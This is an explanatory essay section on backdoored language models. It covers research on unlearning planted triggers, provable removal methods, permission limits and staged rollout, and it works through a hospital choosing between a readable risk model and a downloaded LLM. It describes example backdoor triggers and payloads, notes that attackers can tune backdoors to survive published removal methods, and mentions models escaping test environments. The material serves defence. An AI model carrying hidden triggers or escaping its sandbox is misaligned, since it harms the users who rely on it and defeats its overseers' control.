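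Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one backdoor from a model can affect its other backdoors unevenly. They put eight backdoors into models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the other seven backdoors. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. So did removing a backdoor that made the model write only in capitals or only in lowercase. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect.

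But two backdoors that made the models write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. In the Llama model, they still worked nearly every time. Removing one backdoor disabled another only when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. A user can't check whether an unknown backdoor meets this condition, because measuring the change requires its trigger. All eight triggers were also sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences.

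In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) claim to reduce a backdoor's success rate to about 1% without knowing the trigger or the payload, by training the model on harmless extra data and then making it unlearn that data. However, their full procedure first checks for a backdoor by comparing the model with a clean one, and it leaves the suspect model unchanged if the check finds nothing, so a user who follows it still depends on detection.

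In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and so knew which triggers to test afterwards. Their success rates apply to the backdoors they chose, which are not a random sample of what attackers will make. An attacker can also download the published method and adjust a backdoor until it survives. A user who treats a real model has no known trigger to test, and so cannot measure whether the treatment removed a backdoor. Treatment also changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and any earlier tests need repeating.

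### Proofs that removal works

For some tasks, one can prove that a method removes the influence of any backdoor, even an undetectable one. Suppose inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, with counting starting again at 0 after 999, and the correct answer is always the input times a fixed number. The user knows this rule but doesn't know that the fixed number is 7. A downloaded model gives the right answer for 99% of inputs, but an attacker controls its answers for the other 1%, including its answer for 123, which should be 861.

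To get the answer for 123, the user picks a random number, such as 400, and asks about 400 and about 123 − 400, which wraps round to 723. The model returns 800 and 61, which add up to 861. Each input on its own is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being one the attacker controls. The sum is therefore right at least 98% of the time, and the user can repeat the procedure and take the most common answer. Choosing the bad inputs cleverly doesn't help the attacker, because the user asks about random inputs instead of 123.

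Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind for more realistic functions. If the right answers are close to a weighted sum of the inputs, their method queries the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolates from the outputs to that input. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The method needs no access to the weights and no new training data.

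However, extending the line magnifies the model's errors. In the basic version with 100 inputs, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the user will accept. Another method covers some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, and uses clean examples to rebuild the whole model.

The guarantees depend on assumptions about the task, not the attacker. The user has to know that the correct answers have a suitable form and how the inputs are distributed, which the main theorems take to be uniform. Nobody has shown that good answers to questions in English have such a form. When the right answer is nearly a weighted sum or a shallow decision tree, a readable model would often be good enough, so the proofs are least useful to people who need a large model. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work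 on real models.

### Limiting what the model can do

If none of this settles whether a model is safe, the user can still limit the damage it could do. A backdoor causes harm only if the trigger can reach the model and the model's response can affect something important. A model that sorts a company's own invoices into ten categories, with software that rejects any other output, can misfile an invoice but can't send anyone a malicious link. The same model would be much more dangerous as an agent that reads email from strangers and can make payments.

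Permissions should therefore match the task. A model that summarises documents needs to read them, but it doesn't need to access the internet or change files. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt only works if the model follows it. This enforcement can also fail, as escapes from testing environments have shown.

Users can also introduce a model in stages. They might first run it without acting on its output, then let it affect a few cases with a person checking each one, and only later give it more freedom. This is a good way to catch frequent mistakes, including ones caused by differences between the test data and real use. It won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared, so the model's permissions have to stay limited even after a long period without problems.

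### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 100 get dangerously worse, and wants to identify those patients early. (The figures are invented.) One option is a weighted sum of 12 measurements, such as age and blood pressure, that the hospital's statisticians fitted to its records. The other is a language model with 8 billion weights that reads the doctors' notes. A stranger fine-tuned and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

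The hospital tests both on last year's patients, which neither model has seen, and lets each flag 200. The small model catches 80 of the 100 patients who got worse, and the large one catches 86. The evidence for trusting the two models differs more than their scores:

| Evidence | Small model | Downloaded large model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the mechanism | Doctors can read all 13 numbers (12 weights and a constant) and question odd ones | Nobody can do this |
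| Tests on the hospital's patients | A good guide if future patients are similar | The same, except for inputs that contain a trigger |
| Valid signature | Hardly needed, since the hospital made the model | Shows which account published the file and that the copy is intact |
| Safe file format | Staff can type the numbers in by hand | Rules out malware in the weight file only |
| Training data | The hospital's own records | Unknown, apart from what the uploader wrote |
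| Backdoor removal | Nothing to remove | Might disable some backdoors, with no way to confirm it |
| Limits on use | Useful against ordinary mistakes | Essential |

The large model's advantage may be due to chance. If it caught 12 patients that the small one missed, and the small one caught 6 that the large one missed, the two disagreed about 18 of the patients who got worse. A fair coin tossed 18 times would give a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. If three years of records showed the same ratio, 36 to 18, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

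Either model may underestimate the danger for people with asthma, as the pneumonia models of the 1990s did, but a doctor could notice this by reading the weights only in the small model.

On these figures, the hospital should base its decisions on the small model. It could still use the large one to add patients to the review list, but not to remove any. Together, the two models would have caught 92 of the 100 patients, and if a backdoor made the large model miss someone, the small model would still catch the same 80 as before. Doctors would have more patients to review, perhaps 300 instead of 200, so the fair comparison is with the small model flagging 300 patients on its own, which might do nearly as well.

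A bigger advantage could justify using the large model. If it reliably caught 95 patients and the small one 65, refusing to use it would harm about 30 people a year, while an attack on this hospital might never happen. The hospital could reduce the risk by replacing the stranger's version with a signed base model from an established developer and fine-tuning it on the hospital's own records. It would know who published the base model and what data it was fine-tuned on, although a backdoor from pretraining could remain.

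In either case, the large model should run on a computer without internet access and return only a yes or a no for each patient. Referral letters from outside the hospital could carry a trigger, so the hospital might leave them out of the input. For the first few months, staff could record the model's answers without showing them to the doctors, and compare them with what happened to the patients. The hospital should treat any new version of the file, which would have a different hash, as a new model and repeat this trial period.
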